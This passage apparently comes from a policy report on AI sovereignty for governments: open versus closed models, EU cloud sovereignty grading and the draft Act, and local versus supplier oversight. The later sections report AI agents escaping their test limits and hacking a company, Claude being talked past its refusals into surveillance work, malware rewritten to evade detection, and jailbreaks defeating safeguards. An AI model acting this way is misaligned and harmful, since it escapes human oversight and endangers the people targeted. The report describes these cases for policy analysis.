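L = g + d + u/2.

Suppose the ministry upgrades every six months. With a closed model on the developer's service and a month of testing, L is 0 + 1 + 3 = 4 months. An open-weight model with the same testing and a three-month gap gives 3 + 1 + 3 = 7 months. A closed model that takes five months to reach an isolated network gives 0 + 5 + 3 = 8 months. These delays are invented, but they show that slow delivery can cancel the whole advantage of a closed model.

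A lag of four or seven months should make little difference to much ordinary public-sector work, such as summarising a letter or sorting correspondence, if both models already do the task well. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) finds that the leading open models can also do many of the programming and agent tasks that closed models can. The lag matters more when the work is near the limit of what any model can do, or when an attacker may have the newer model.

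Patient files are harder because they are long. Mozilla reports a test in which models had to find several facts scattered through a million-token text. Google's closed Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89 per cent and the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro 41 per cent. A 300-page file is much shorter, but finding an allergy on page 212 is the same kind of task. The ministry could have the model read the file in sections and list the allergies in each before writing the summary.

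Closed models also lead in expert office work. On a test of such work, Mozilla gives Claude Fable 5 a lead of 92 points over Kimi K3 on the Elo scale, which chess players use for ratings. The usual formula turns this into an expected success rate in direct comparisons of

1 / (1 + 10^(−92/400)) ≈ 0.63.

Graders would therefore prefer Fable 5's work about 63 times in 100, a clear lead, but Kimi does as well or better on many tasks. None of these tests used the ministry's own files or, in many countries, its language. Before choosing, the ministry should give both kinds of model a few hundred real files with known allergies and count how many allergies each leaves out.

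### When the best weights are Chinese

Many of the strongest open-weight models come from China. Lambert (2026), in *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, observed in February that Chinese models had replaced the American company Meta's at the centre of discussion. In August, eight of the ten models that processed the most text on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, were open-weight. Mozilla counts seven of those eight as Chinese.

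A downloaded model is less exposed to the Chinese state than a Chinese online service is. China's intelligence law can oblige Moonshot to cooperate, but Moonshot has no access to a copy on a ministry's disk. The model cannot send patient files anywhere unless the surrounding software gives it a connection. An agent that can browse the web or send messages carries more risk, so the ministry should limit the agent's connections, as it should with any model.

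A downloaded model still has whatever behaviour was built into its weights. A Chinese model may avoid subjects that are sensitive in Beijing, which matters more to a foreign ministry than to a hospital. Weights from any country could contain hidden sabotage, but a government may reasonably worry more about a developer subject to a rival state. Chinese companies could also stop publishing weights for new versions, by choice or because their government stops them. The US government might also apply pressure. According to Mozilla, it considered banning open models in the summer of 2026 but decided against it.

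By Raschka's figures, a ministry that avoided the problem by choosing Amazon's Ergo over Kimi K3.1 Pro in December 2026 would be using a model about three months further behind. For summarising patient files, that lag is probably worth accepting if Ergo passes the ministry's own tests. The choice is harder for a cyber defence team, since the leading open-weight model on the tests Barry describes is also Chinese.

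### What suppliers sell as sovereignty

In July 2026, Meinhardt and colleagues reviewed public information on the main sovereignty initiatives of Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, AWS and OpenAI, and on a looser selection of smaller companies around the world. They conclude that the products often shift a country's dependence without ending it. OpenAI, for instance, had 18 national initiatives under way, but its partners cannot inspect or modify the underlying models, and the company decided on its own to shelve its British data centre project. Smaller companies that offer an alternative to the large American ones still mostly rely on foreign chips, cloud partnerships or models.

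Critics call this "sovereignty washing", or selling continued dependence as independence. Definitions of sovereignty often suit the seller. *Buying a Data Center Doesn't Make You Sovereign* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a sponsored article in which two companies that sell AI infrastructure, Nvidia and the computer maker HPE, defined sovereign AI as owning and controlling one's own AI infrastructure.

The survey relied mainly on suppliers' announcements and tested no products, so it is a better guide to what suppliers offer than to how the systems perform. It also did not map disconnected installations, because little about them is public. Stanford HAI has received money from Nvidia, Google, Microsoft and AWS, and one of the four authors is a consultant to Google. The authors say they worked independently, and their main finding is unlikely to have suited those companies. Their advice that governments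 should accept some dependence on American suppliers suits the funders better, though Brinsa cites a Brookings report that also describes complete self-sufficiency as infeasible for almost any country.

Changing how a country depends on a foreign company can still be an improvement, even if the dependence remains. If the health ministry moves from a developer's service to a local operator, the foreign developer can no longer cut it off overnight. It can only withhold updates, which gives the ministry months to find a replacement. It is fair to accuse a supplier of sovereignty washing when it presents such an arrangement as full ownership. The accusation is less fair to OpenAI, which openly says that it is not offering countries their own models.

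The suppliers' main argument is that advanced models are hard to host. Amazon points out that building the infrastructure can take years of investment and specialist knowledge, and that AI chips are scarce. Many health ministries could not hire a team to run a large model safely, and a badly maintained domestic server may expose patients' data more than a well-run foreign cloud. ITZBund, the German federal government's main IT provider, says in a testimonial published by AWS that the sovereign cloud gives it stronger protection and AWS's full capabilities. Testimonials on a supplier's website are weak evidence of quality, though this one comes from a body with strict legal duties.

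A large organisation can use different arrangements for different tasks. According to Dina, the aircraft maker Airbus is moving 70 of its roughly 900 applications from AWS to the French cloud company Scaleway, under a contract worth more than €50 million. The health ministry could similarly keep patient files on its own machines and use a developer's newest model to draft public leaflets, which contain nothing secret and can wait a week if the service stops.

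## How Europe grades sovereignty when it buys cloud and AI services

Public buyers need a way to grade cloud services on sovereignty, because every bidder will claim to offer a "sovereign" cloud. *The Commission moves forward on cloud sovereignty* (2025) announced a six-year tender for cloud services for the EU's own institutions and agencies, with a new scheme for grading the bids. In June 2026 the European Commission proposed a law that would apply a different set of grades across the whole public sector. Both schemes examine the operator, the company running the machines, far more closely than the AI model that runs on them.

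### A minimum grade and a score

The marking scheme, set out in the European Commission's *Cloud Sovereignty Framework* (2025), has eight objectives, ranging from ownership to energy use. On each one, a bid receives a Sovereignty Effectiveness Assurance Level, or SEAL:

- **SEAL-0:** organisations outside the EU have exclusive control, under foreign law.
- **SEAL-1:** EU law formally applies but is hard to enforce, and outsiders still have exclusive control.
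- **SEAL-2:** EU law is enforceable, but outsiders have indirect control and the service still depends on them in important ways.
- **SEAL-3:** outsiders have only marginal control.
- **SEAL-4:** the EU has complete control, with no critical dependency on anyone outside it.

The buyer sets a minimum grade and rejects any bid that falls below it on any objective. A bid's overall grade is its lowest grade, so high grades on seven objectives cannot offset a low grade on the eighth.

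The bids that survive also get a Sovereignty Score, which counts towards their mark for quality. If a bidder earns pₙ points out of a possible mₙ on objective n, and that objective has weight wₙ, the score is

S = Σ (pₙ / mₙ) × wₙ.

The table applies the Commission's weights to two invented bidders, with each result given out of 100.

| Objective | Weight | A's result | A's points | B's result | B's points |
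|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy: ownership, funding, decision-making | 15% | 80 | 12 | 70 | 10.5 |
| Law: exposure to foreign authorities | 10% | 70 | 7 | 20 | 2 |
| Data and AI | 10% | 90 | 9 | 90 | 9 |
| Operations: staff, support, ease of leaving | 15% | 75 | 11.25 | 90 | 13.5 |
| Supply chain | 20% | 40 | 8 | 80 | 16 |
| Technology: openness and standards | 15% | 60 | 9 | 90 | 13.5 |
| Security and compliance | 10% | 85 | 8.5 | 95 | 9.5 |
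| Environment | 5% | 50 | 2.5 | 80 | 4 |
| **Total** | **100%** | | **67.25** | | **78** |

Bidder B scores more than ten points higher than Bidder A. But suppose B gets only SEAL-1 because of its legal exposure, while A gets at least SEAL-2 in every category. If the minimum is SEAL-2, the buyer excludes B without comparing their total scores.

B loses only 8 points out of 100 for its legal weakness. The Commission gave law and security low weights because its procurement procedure already contained safeguards in both areas. A buyer that copied the weights without those safeguards, or without the minimum grade, could choose B. Singh and Sengupta's formula for national sovereignty has the same flaw, since a high result on one measure can hide a low result on another.

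The minimum grade excludes the worst cases, but above it a strength in one area can still offset a weakness in an unrelated one. Ten extra marks for the supply chain add 2 points, enough to offset a loss of twenty marks on data and AI. A ministry that cares mainly about who sees its prompts would need different weights.

### From SEAL-2 to SEAL-4

In guidance published after the tender, the European Commission summarised what each grade from SEAL-2 upwards requires. These are the parts that bear most directly on monitoring, intervention and audit:

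| | SEAL-2 | SEAL-3 | SEAL-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logs | Available | Recorded in the EU in real time | Impossible to alter |
| Security | Level 2 testing; local operations; immediate reporting | Level 3 testing | Level 4 or 5 testing; links with the EU's cybersecurity agency |
| Audits | Allowed, including of critical suppliers | Auditors can also examine the service's architecture | European teams do the auditing; every supplier is open to it |
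| AI | No requirement about origin | Designed in the EU | Open and European |
| Foreign supplier withdraws its technology | Service continues without updates or security fixes | Service is guaranteed to continue | No dependence on non-EU suppliers |

The testing levels appear to be those of the Common Criteria, an international standard under which laboratories examine products with increasing rigour from level 1 to level 7.

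The log requirements make tampering harder, but the summary does not specify what the logs must contain. A benefits agency could keep an unalterable SEAL-4 log that omits the model version or the guidance the model retrieved, and a tribunal could not then reconstruct the decision.

The grade also depends on which services the buyer considers critical. The Commission recommends including at least computing, storage, networks, security, identity management and critical platform services (the ready-made tools on which customers build applications). A language model might count as a platform service, but the list does not name it. A ministry that wants the requirement for European-designed AI to affect a bidder's grade should therefore list the model service as critical.

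### The first tender and its winners

In April 2026, the Commission chose four suppliers for contracts worth up to €180 million in total. Suppliers had to reach at least SEAL-2. According to the European Commission's *Commission advances cloud sovereignty through strategic procurement* (2026), three of the four reached SEAL-3: the German company STACKIT, the French company Scaleway, and a partnership of Luxembourg's Post Telecom with the French companies OVHcloud and CleverCloud. All three develop their own technology.

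The fourth winner, a group led by the Belgian telecoms company Proximus, reached SEAL-2. It uses S3NS, the Thales-controlled company that runs Google's cloud software in France. Its partners also include Mistral. It is the only winner that the announcement links to a European developer of large language models, and it has the lowest grade of the four. That makes sense for a cloud tender, but it shows that buyers may learn little about an AI model from a SEAL grade.

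The Commission overstated the protection SEAL-3 offers when it described these services as immune from supply chain disruption by organisations outside the EU. It concedes in its own guidance that Europe still depends on foreign chips, and the United States could stop a SEAL-3 supplier from expanding or replacing its machines by refusing to license new ones. The claim is more convincing for software that the supplier writes and maintains itself.

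Chips are also why no bidder can reach SEAL-4, the top grade, which requires a European supply chain from the chips upwards. The Commission suggests temporarily relaxing this requirement so that the grades could separate suppliers that now look alike, for example by how well they could resist a hostile takeover. That would make the scale more useful, but calling the relaxed grade "Full Digital Sovereignty" would mislead buyers about where the chips come from, so the Commission should also rename it.

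The other lesson is that grading takes a lot of work. Bidders described themselves, and officials had to check the descriptions. The guidance has 43 questions, though the European Commission's *Sovereign Cloud Framework explained* (2026) counts 48 criteria. Nineteen of the questions apply separately to every technical layer, so a bid with six layers needs 114 answers to those alone. Officials also have to check the bidder's subcontractors and suppliers, because a dependency may lie several companies away. A small town's purchasing office could hardly repeat the exercise in its present form, and the Commission wants to standardise the questions and the evidence.

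### Four levels for the whole public sector

The European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), proposed on 3 June, would move much of this checking from the buyer to auditors and national authorities. A cloud service would obtain one of four *Union assurance levels*, and recognition in one member state would count in all of them. The European Commission's *Annexes to the Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) give the criteria, of which these are the most important:

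| Level | Who may run the service | Staff and data | Foreign software |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A company established in the EU, even if foreigners control it | Data and telemetry stay in the EU unless the public body asks otherwise; support may come from abroad under safeguards | No special rules on who owns it |
| 2 | As level 1, but a foreign-controlled company must show that outsiders cannot reach the data, disrupt the service or impose their sanctions | Staff and support are also in the EU; foreign organisations may not train their AI on data from the service | Auditors examine security-relevant code; the company blocks remote interference and has a replacement plan |
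| 3 | A company free of foreign control, with an exception for approved countries | Staff are EU citizens | As level 2 |
| 4 | A company free of foreign control, without exceptions | Staff are EU citizens; the service needs the highest cybersecurity certificate | No foreign organisation may control how the software develops |

The Act's levels do not correspond to the SEAL grades. The Act's criteria exclude hardware, so a European cloud running on American chips could reach level 4 but not SEAL-4. S3NS might also rate higher under the Act than under SEAL. Level 3 depends mainly on who controls the operator, and it permits foreign software if the operator can block interference, has the important code audited and knows how it would replace the software. Thales controls S3NS, but an auditor would still have to consider whether Google's commercial relationship with S3NS gives it influence over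 strategic decisions.

The AWS European Sovereign Cloud could reach level 2 at most, because its parent company is American. It might not reach even that, because AWS would have to show that no foreign state or organisation can obtain customers' data, despite the CLOUD Act. Hardware that keeps AWS's staff out of that data might persuade an auditor. The Commission seems doubtful. It writes in the proposal's introduction that suppliers' special versions for Europe do not solve the problems of foreign law and possible disruption, yet its level 2 criteria leave room for such versions to qualify.

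For level 1, the company assesses itself and takes responsibility for the result. A national authority then reviews the company's evidence, except that small and medium-sized companies get recognition automatically. For the higher levels, the company hires an independent auditor. The authority has 60 days to assess the application, and authorities in other member states have another 60 to object. If they cannot agree, the Commission can decide.

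The company chooses and pays the auditor, so it may be tempted to find a lenient one, as in audits of AI developers. The proposal limits this by barring auditors that have sold the company related services in the previous 12 months or audited it under these rules in the previous ten years, and by banning fees that depend on the outcome. The company must submit the audit for review every year, and a national authority can inspect its premises, question its staff and impose fines.

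### Which public bodies need which level

Ministries, councils and other public bodies could normally buy only cloud services that meet at least Level 1. To decide which bodies need a higher level, each member state would carry out a risk assessment within a year of the law entering into force and repeat it at least every two years.

In the assessment, the member state identifies activities that help preserve "public order" in defence, national security, policing, justice and border management, and in essential sectors such as energy, transport and health. It then assigns each activity to level 2, 3 or 4, based on how sensitive the data is, the danger of foreign access and the effects of an interruption. The Commission expects the most critical activities, including defence, to need level 4. It does not expect most public services to need level 3 or 4.

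Countries could plausibly assign different levels to a hospital AI assistant that summarises patient files. One might decide that losing it would endanger public order, while another might decide that doctors can do without it. The Commission would publish a common method and could impose a level if it thought a country had chosen badly. A body that had to switch services would get at most 12 months, which is short for a system that staff rely on every day.

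Buyers could depart from the rules if no suitable recognised service existed, if a similar tender in the previous year had attracted no suitable bids, or if compliance would cost disproportionately more. The last exception could end up covering many purchases, because sovereign clouds often cost more than ordinary ones and the proposal does not define how much extra is disproportionate.

### How the proposal treats AI

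The definition of a cloud service includes remote access to an AI system that someone else hosts. A ministry that sends prompts to a chatbot in a supplier's data centre is therefore using a cloud service, which needs a Union assurance level. But the tenth recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, limits this to "the delivery and making available" of the system and excludes the AI system itself and its underlying model.

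Suppose a European company offers the ministry an assistant based on an American developer's model. If the company forwards the ministry's prompts to the developer's machines in Virginia, it breaks the rule that data must stay in the EU, unless the service is at one of the lower levels and the ministry has asked for the transfer. The developer would probably also count as a subcontractor and have to meet the criteria itself. If the European company holds the weights and runs the model on its own machines, the developer's nationality need not affect the level. The recital's wording would allow even a level 4 service to run a downloaded American or Chinese model.

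The model's origin can matter elsewhere in a tender. Public bodies buying innovative cloud services or AI systems would have to give some credit for European technology, including models developed in the EU. The Commission suggests a maximum of 15 points out of 120, and the credit must not decide who wins. Fifteen points might change the result of a close tender but would not exclude a foreign model that performed much better.

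The proposal also includes public computing power for frontier AI projects, provided at least three member states take part. That could eventually give ministries a European alternative, but it does not help a ministry choosing a model now.

### The case for the Act

The Commission's main evidence is that European companies' share of Europe's cloud market fell from 29 per cent in 2017 to 15 per cent in 2022 and has not recovered, while three foreign companies hold more than 70 per cent. Foreign law can apply to the data these three companies handle, and a decision made abroad can interrupt their services. Nine days after the Commission published the proposal, the US government's order led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5. An article on Mondaq, a legal commentary site, argued that the suspension drew more attention to these dangers than any policy paper could have.

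Market share shows how many services a single foreign order might affect, and how little spare European capacity there might be if customers had to leave foreign providers at the same time. It does not by itself show that European governments are unsafe.

A common scheme could also help smaller suppliers. France has its own qualification, SecNumCloud, and other countries have developed or are developing their own. A Dutch company that wants to sell to several governments may therefore have to prove much the same things repeatedly. If those governments all recognised one audit, the company could use the same result for each of them. This is probably the least contentious benefit of the proposal.

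### American objections and European doubts

American companies complain that the proposed Cloud and AI Development Act is discriminatory. CCIA, a trade association whose members include Amazon and Google, responded on the day the proposal appeared with *Discriminatory EU Cloud and AI Development Act Risks Severe Market Fragmentation* (Peters, 2026). *Cloud and AI development act* (2026), a European Parliament briefing updated on 18 November, reports that several European organisations support the proposal, while the critics who call it discriminatory are mostly from outside the EU.

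The charge of protectionism is weakest for levels 1 and 2, which are open to American-owned companies with a European establishment. It is stronger for level 3, where a foreign company can qualify only if the Commission approves its home country. That country must have no power to make the company disrupt its service, enforce sanctions that European law does not accept, or withhold advanced technology. These conditions address a real danger, and given the June order, it is hard to see how the United States could meet them. The country must also open its own cloud market and government contracts to European companies. That requirement is reasonable in a trade negotiation, but it does not make a ministry's data safer.

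World Trade Organization rules on government purchasing allow restrictions that are necessary to protect public order, which helps explain why the Commission built the proposal around that phrase. The more activities a member state places in the upper levels, the harder the restrictions will be to defend as necessary.

Well before this proposal, the US Trade Representative used its annual reports on trade barriers to criticise SecNumCloud's limits on foreign ownership and plans for similar limits in an EU-wide cybersecurity certificate for clouds. Within Europe, France wanted the highest level of the certificate to guarantee immunity from foreign law, while a group including the Netherlands, Ireland and Sweden worried about losing capable suppliers and breaching trade commitments. A 2024 draft dropped the immunity requirement, and the EU has still not adopted the certificate. The new proposal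 reopens this disagreement in a law that governments must negotiate openly. Its level 2 relies on the unfinished certificate, but suppliers can use national certificates or other proof until it is ready.

Inside Global Tech, a blog by the law firm Covington, warns that suppliers will not know which levels they need until every country has finished its risk assessment, and that public bodies may postpone moving to the cloud while they wait. It adds that countries may grade the same activity differently. Covington advises companies that do business in Europe, but its concern about delay is sound. The Commission could reduce the delay by publishing its assessment method early, with worked examples for common services.

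Other critics think the proposal will probably preserve the status quo. Open Future's *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal* (2026), by Zuzanna Warso and the law scholar Kristina Irion, argues that the proposal treats dependence on foreign companies as an information security problem, and that its public order test is too narrow to build demand for open, interoperable European technology.

The two sets of critics predict incompatible results from the same assessments. If governments reserve levels 3 and 4 for a few defence and police systems, American companies will keep most of their public customers and Open Future will be largely right. If governments also apply those levels to hospitals, tax offices and benefits agencies, the companies' losses could be substantial. The text permits both outcomes, but the first is more likely because the Commission expects most services to stay below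 level 3.

The proposal is not yet law. The European Parliament's *Cloud and AI Development Act* explains that Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, have an equal say and must agree on the text. The Parliament's briefing still listed it as legislation in progress in November 2026. Euronews' *EU lawmakers seek to boost Europe's cloud and AI infrastructure* (2026) reported that lawmakers were pushing to reduce dependence on foreign cloud companies. Under the Commission's text, the rules would apply a year after entry into force. Even if the law entered into force in mid-2027, public bodies would not have to follow the rules until mid-2028, and some could take another year to move.

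### What the grades miss about a model

Both schemes are most informative about outside interference. A good grade means someone has checked things a ministry could not easily find out alone: who owns the operator, where its staff and machines are, and whether a foreign government could access the data or stop the service.

The Act's criteria and the SEAL grades are less informative about monitoring. The Act's criteria require telemetry to stay in the EU, but do not require the operator to give the ministry a log of prompts, replies and an agent's actions. An auditor may inspect access logs, but to check that data has stayed in Europe rather than to monitor the AI system. The SEAL grades do require logs, but not the records that would explain a decision.

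The grades also do not show whether a ministry can control changes to its model. The SEAL criteria consider how far AI models are developed, trained, hosted and governed in the EU, which matters for dependence. But a ministry renting a European model that its developer updates every month may have less control over changes than one running a fixed copy of a foreign open-weight model.

An auditor working under the Act can ask for documents giving a model's name, version and training sources, to check that foreign organisations are not using the ministry's data to train their AI. The criteria do not require the auditor to test whether the model omits allergies from patient files or wrongly refuses benefit claims. The EU's AI Act regulates such risks but, as the Commission notes, does not cover sovereignty. The two laws therefore largely fail to regulate who may withdraw or alter a government's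 model.

Parliament and the Council could close part of this gap with a small change that requires replacement plans for AI models. For ordinary foreign software, levels 2 and 3 already require a plan for replacing a component if its maker fails or a foreign state restricts it. The recital appears to exclude models from that requirement, although the US government restricted one in June. Until the text changes, a ministry that wants a replacement plan for its model will have to put one in the contract.

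## Whether local control improves or weakens safety oversight

A high sovereignty grade gives a ministry some assurance that outsiders cannot interfere with its AI system. Somebody still has to judge whether the system is safe and whether the ministry uses it properly. Suppliers now do much of this work, and many governments would rather have their own regulators, courts and parliaments do it.

One argument for local oversight is that whoever oversees an AI system should answer to the people it affects, and that only institutions in their own country do. A woman who loses her housing benefit because of an AI system's decision can appeal to a tribunal, complain to her member of parliament and vote against the government. She has no such power over a developer in California. The developer also has a commercial reason to play down faults in its product, and it must obey the American government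 even when an order harms other countries.

### Accountability at home

National institutions can question ministers about AI safety in public. Suppliers testify before foreign parliaments too, but voters cannot remove a supplier's executives as they can a government. The House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026) is a letter from Chi Onwurah, who chairs the science committee, to Britain's minister for AI. She wrote after OpenAI's agents had escaped their test limits in July and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. She asked what reporting rules covered such incidents and whether developers' voluntary commitments were still enough. She gave the minister two weeks to reply and said she intended to publish the response.

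The same letter is a warning that national institutions may have close ties to foreign suppliers. Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, chairs ARIA, a public body that funds research, much of it on AI. Anthropic had just appointed him to a global lobbying role, and he meant to keep both jobs. Onwurah called this a clear conflict of interest.

The argument also depends on the people affected living in the country that runs the system. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a local state security bureau in China that used Claude to write daily briefings on dissidents abroad. The bureau wanted the gathering point and route of a pro-democracy march in Vancouver. The marchers cannot vote in China and have little hope of suing the bureau there successfully, so local oversight of that system would not help them.

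### Who has a reason to hide faults

OpenAI waited 29 days to tell Australia about the Medicare intrusion, so the worry about suppliers is well founded. But governments have embarrassing faults too. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) describes a British bill that would make essential services, such as energy and water, report serious cyberattacks within 24 hours. The government promised only to review whether the rules should apply to its own services. A cyberattack had forced the work and pensions ministry's services offline the week before.

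Suppliers sometimes publish their failures. Anthropic reports that Claude refused a Chinese user's request for a weekly report on suppressing unrest, but complied when the user rephrased it, writing guidance that named ten private citizens as targets for "control". In another case, Claude complied over many sessions without any intervention. Claude refused explicit requests from two Iranian security units to profile people, but helped them build much of their surveillance software.

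These admissions count in Anthropic's favour, but the company chose which cases to publish and when, and outsiders cannot tell how many it missed. Moving oversight from the supplier to the ministry would mainly change whose faults stay hidden, so the claimant needs an examiner independent of both.

### Answering to another state

The third worry is the best supported. The June 2026 order cut off every foreign user of Fable 5 within hours. Meinhardt and colleagues note that OpenAI runs its programme for partner countries in coordination with the US government, and they warn that partners may become tied to American interests.

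Suppliers' ethical limits can also favour their own country's citizens. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon prohibited mass surveillance of Americans but allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence, so a French citizen could not rely on them for the same protection from the American military.

However, the customer's government has less power to pressure a supplier that answers to another state. This makes it harder for the government to protect its citizens, but also to spy on them.

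### What a supplier sees across customers

Local overseers lose some of the supplier's wider view of misuse. Over eight months, Anthropic disrupted operations by spies, criminals, propagandists and spyware sellers, and several of these cases depended on evidence that no single target had.

One group, whose activity fits public reporting on a Russian espionage unit, used AI to build malware, register websites and send deceptive emails. It planned or carried out attacks on more than 20 organisations, including ministries and embassies, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. When a security product detected one of its tools, its agents rewrote the tool until the product no longer detected it. Each target might have noticed a strange email or a suspicious login, while Anthropic could see the group's plans, tools and other targets.

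Suppliers can also connect accounts that look unrelated. Anthropic used shared infrastructure to link two groups of accounts that monitored Chinese dissidents, and it traced 16 Iranian accounts to two units that fed the same case-management system. It also studied 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse in the year to March 2026, and used the patterns to improve its classifiers. Attackers can also reveal their methods to a chatbot. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes a covert influence network that had ChatGPT polish its internal work reports, which showed how the network tried to stay hidden.

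Even so, each supplier sees only part of an attacker's operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) reports that attackers seldom stay on one platform and may use different models at different stages. Detection can also be slow. In one of Anthropic's cases, criminals used a customer's stolen access key for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

In these cases the evidence came mostly from the attackers' own accounts, so a ministry would not lose it by moving its assistant onto its own machines. Anthropic could still discover that a spy was preparing to attack the ministry, and could warn it. But the supplier would no longer see the ministry's own traffic, so it could not match a hidden instruction in the ministry's documents with the same one in other customers' documents.

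The supplier loses much more visibility when the attackers themselves switch to downloaded models, and a ministry cannot prevent that by renting its own model from a company in California.

### Fixes that arrive late and weights that stay out

A supplier that hosts a model can fix it for all users at once, as Anthropic did when it added a filter to Fable 5 in July 2026. A copy on a closed network would not have had that filter until someone delivered, tested and installed it.

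The delay is less dangerous when only vetted officials can use the model, since few of them will try to make it write attack code. They might also prefer to work without a filter that blocks harmless programming requests. But if the model has a known weakness to instructions hidden in files, an outsider can exploit it with one contaminated file, even if the official who opens the file does nothing wrong.

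A developer that publishes an open-weight model has no register of who downloaded it, so it may not know whom to warn about a fault. It can take the file off its website and release a repaired version, but it cannot delete the old copies or make anyone replace them. Users can also retrain the model to remove its refusals. Because the developer cannot disable downloaded copies, it cannot cut off a ministry that relies on the model or a criminal who misuses it.

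Publishing a model's weights can improve safety because outsiders can inspect them and find faults that the developer missed or kept quiet. This helps most with models that are useful to a ministry but add little to what an attacker can already do. If a model could substantially help someone build a biological weapon, the chance of a better inspection would not make up for losing the ability to withdraw it.

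### Who is able to judge a frontier model

Britain's AI Security Institute is one of the best-equipped public bodies for this work. The science department, DSIT, reports in its 2025–26 accounts that the institute has more than 100 technical staff, has tested over 30 of the most advanced models and has access agreements with the main frontier developers. The government promised it another £120 million ($161 million) in October 2026, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

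The American equivalent, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the standards agency NIST and has far less money. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) puts its budget at $11.0 million and the request for the 2027 fiscal year at $28.0 million. IFP, an American think tank, counts about $15 million for 2026 because it includes part of a loan, and estimates that even a minimal centre doing basic evaluations would need $26 million a year. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, agreed in January that the centre could use more resources, according to FedScoop (2026).

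If the country with most of the leading developers spends so little on testing their models, a small state is unlikely to do better alone. The British institute warned in July that low-budget tests can understate how dangerous a model is in cyberattacks, according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). Part of the reason is that a short test can miss a rare success. If a model succeeds at a difficult attack on 2 per cent of independent attempts, ten attempts reveal the ability only 18 per cent of the time, while 200 attempts reveal it 98 per cent of the time. At a hypothetical price of $50 an attempt, the first test costs $500 and the second $10,000. An institute that can afford only the first test could conclude in good faith that the model cannot carry out the attack, even though a well-funded criminal could get it to succeed.

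A well-funded state with 100 specialists can learn a good deal about a model, but it cannot certify that the model is safe. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that the British institute told the prime minister in November that there is "no reliable evidence" that today's safety techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems.

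Most ministries have an easier question to answer, such as whether a benefits agency's assistant applies the joint-account rule correctly. The agency's own caseworkers can judge that better than anyone at a frontier developer. The shortage of experts is a strong argument against leaving each state to test alone for dangerous abilities or hidden behaviour, but it does little to weaken the case for local checks on everyday decisions.

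Those checks need permanent staff because the system keeps changing. Singh and Sengupta criticise India for investing in computing power and domestic models without a coordinated way to manage updates, correct bias and control how models behave once in use. They warn that the country may acquire the components of sovereignty without achieving it.

### Who checks the state

Of the cases Anthropic describes, the one from Mali is the most troubling for advocates of local control. A consultant who probably worked with the state intelligence service used Claude to do most of the engineering on Lakana 360, a platform that monitors about 25 million SIM cards on all three national mobile networks. It collects call records, text messages and voice calls, flags people who use encryption, and can recognise a speaker who has changed SIM cards.

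Malian law requires a court order before anyone discloses some of these records. The consultant asked for that check to be removed from the part of the platform that writes a dossier on any phone number, and for its data to be kept indefinitely. Both changes were made. Anthropic banned the account, which ended Claude's help with the design, but the ban could not stop the platform because it runs on local machines with a local language model.

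Lakana 360 would do well on many tests of sovereignty, because its data stays in Mali and no foreign supplier can read its prompts or switch off its model. Those same features give Malian journalists reason to be afraid. The American State Department and Human Rights Watch have documented Mali's security services detaining and abducting journalists and opposition figures.

Keeping records at home has the same double effect in milder cases. If an American court cannot obtain a log, a foreign victim's lawyer or an international inquiry may not be able to obtain it either. If the ministry then marks the log secret, the country's own citizens cannot see it. The EU's AI Act does not prevent this for systems that a state uses only for national security, because it exempts them.

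A state can reduce the danger by dividing control among its own institutions. The police might run an AI system, while an independent body keeps a copy of its logs and a court can order their release. This works only if the police cannot appoint the head of that body or erase the logs first. It also requires courts strong enough to restrain the government, because changing where the servers are located will not make up for weak ones.

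A foreign supplier is an unreliable substitute for such institutions, partly because it also wants customers. OpenAI's first major partner abroad for Stargate, its data centre programme, was the United Arab Emirates, which the research organisation Freedom House rates "not free". Meinhardt and colleagues report OpenAI's answer that working with non-democratic governments can help them become more liberal. That may happen over many years, but OpenAI has an obvious interest in believing it. Anthropic has high confidence that a covert operation on its service was linked to Emirati officials. The operation ran about 300 fake influencer accounts and wrote testimony for supposedly independent speakers at the UN Human Rights Council. Anthropic could discover this only because it hosted the model the operators were using.

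### Company limits and elected governments

Dario Amodei of Anthropic is the best-known defender of suppliers' limits on how states use AI. He refused to drop the last of them in the Pentagon dispute, arguing in part that existing law may permit kinds of surveillance that no parliament ever debated.

Pete Hegseth at the Pentagon saw this as a corporate veto. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, argued more broadly in November that AI's future "must be shaped by elected governments serving the public". Burnham was arguing for rules that bind developers, and he also wants independent experts to check them. He does not side with Hegseth on every point, but both reject the idea that companies should have the final say.

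They have a strong point about legitimacy, since nobody elected Amodei and a company can change its usage policy without a vote. But elections do little for people who cannot vote in them, such as the marchers in Vancouver, and many governments that buy AI do not hold free elections.

The word "veto" also overstates a supplier's power when a competitor is willing to sell, as OpenAI was. A limit that only one company observes may delay or embarrass a government but will seldom stop it. If every capable supplier observed the same limit, it would protect people much better, but Hegseth's objection would also be much more serious.

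The Malian case suggests that such limits are easiest to defend when they are consistent with local law. Mali itself requires a court order for surveillance, so Anthropic was not overriding Malian law when it enforced its policy against surveillance without consent. In the Pentagon dispute, the government insisted that it wanted only lawful uses. A supplier that refuses lawful uses is making a political judgement. It is free to do so about its own product, but it should publish the limit before the customer builds on the model. Where courts and parliaments work, they are better placed than suppliers to decide what the state may do.

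### Joint testing

States can share safety testing that few of them can do alone. The American and British AI safety institutes jointly tested an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet before Anthropic released it in October 2024. Publicly known jailbreaks got past the tested safeguards in most cases. The institutes could publish this finding but had no power to delay the release.

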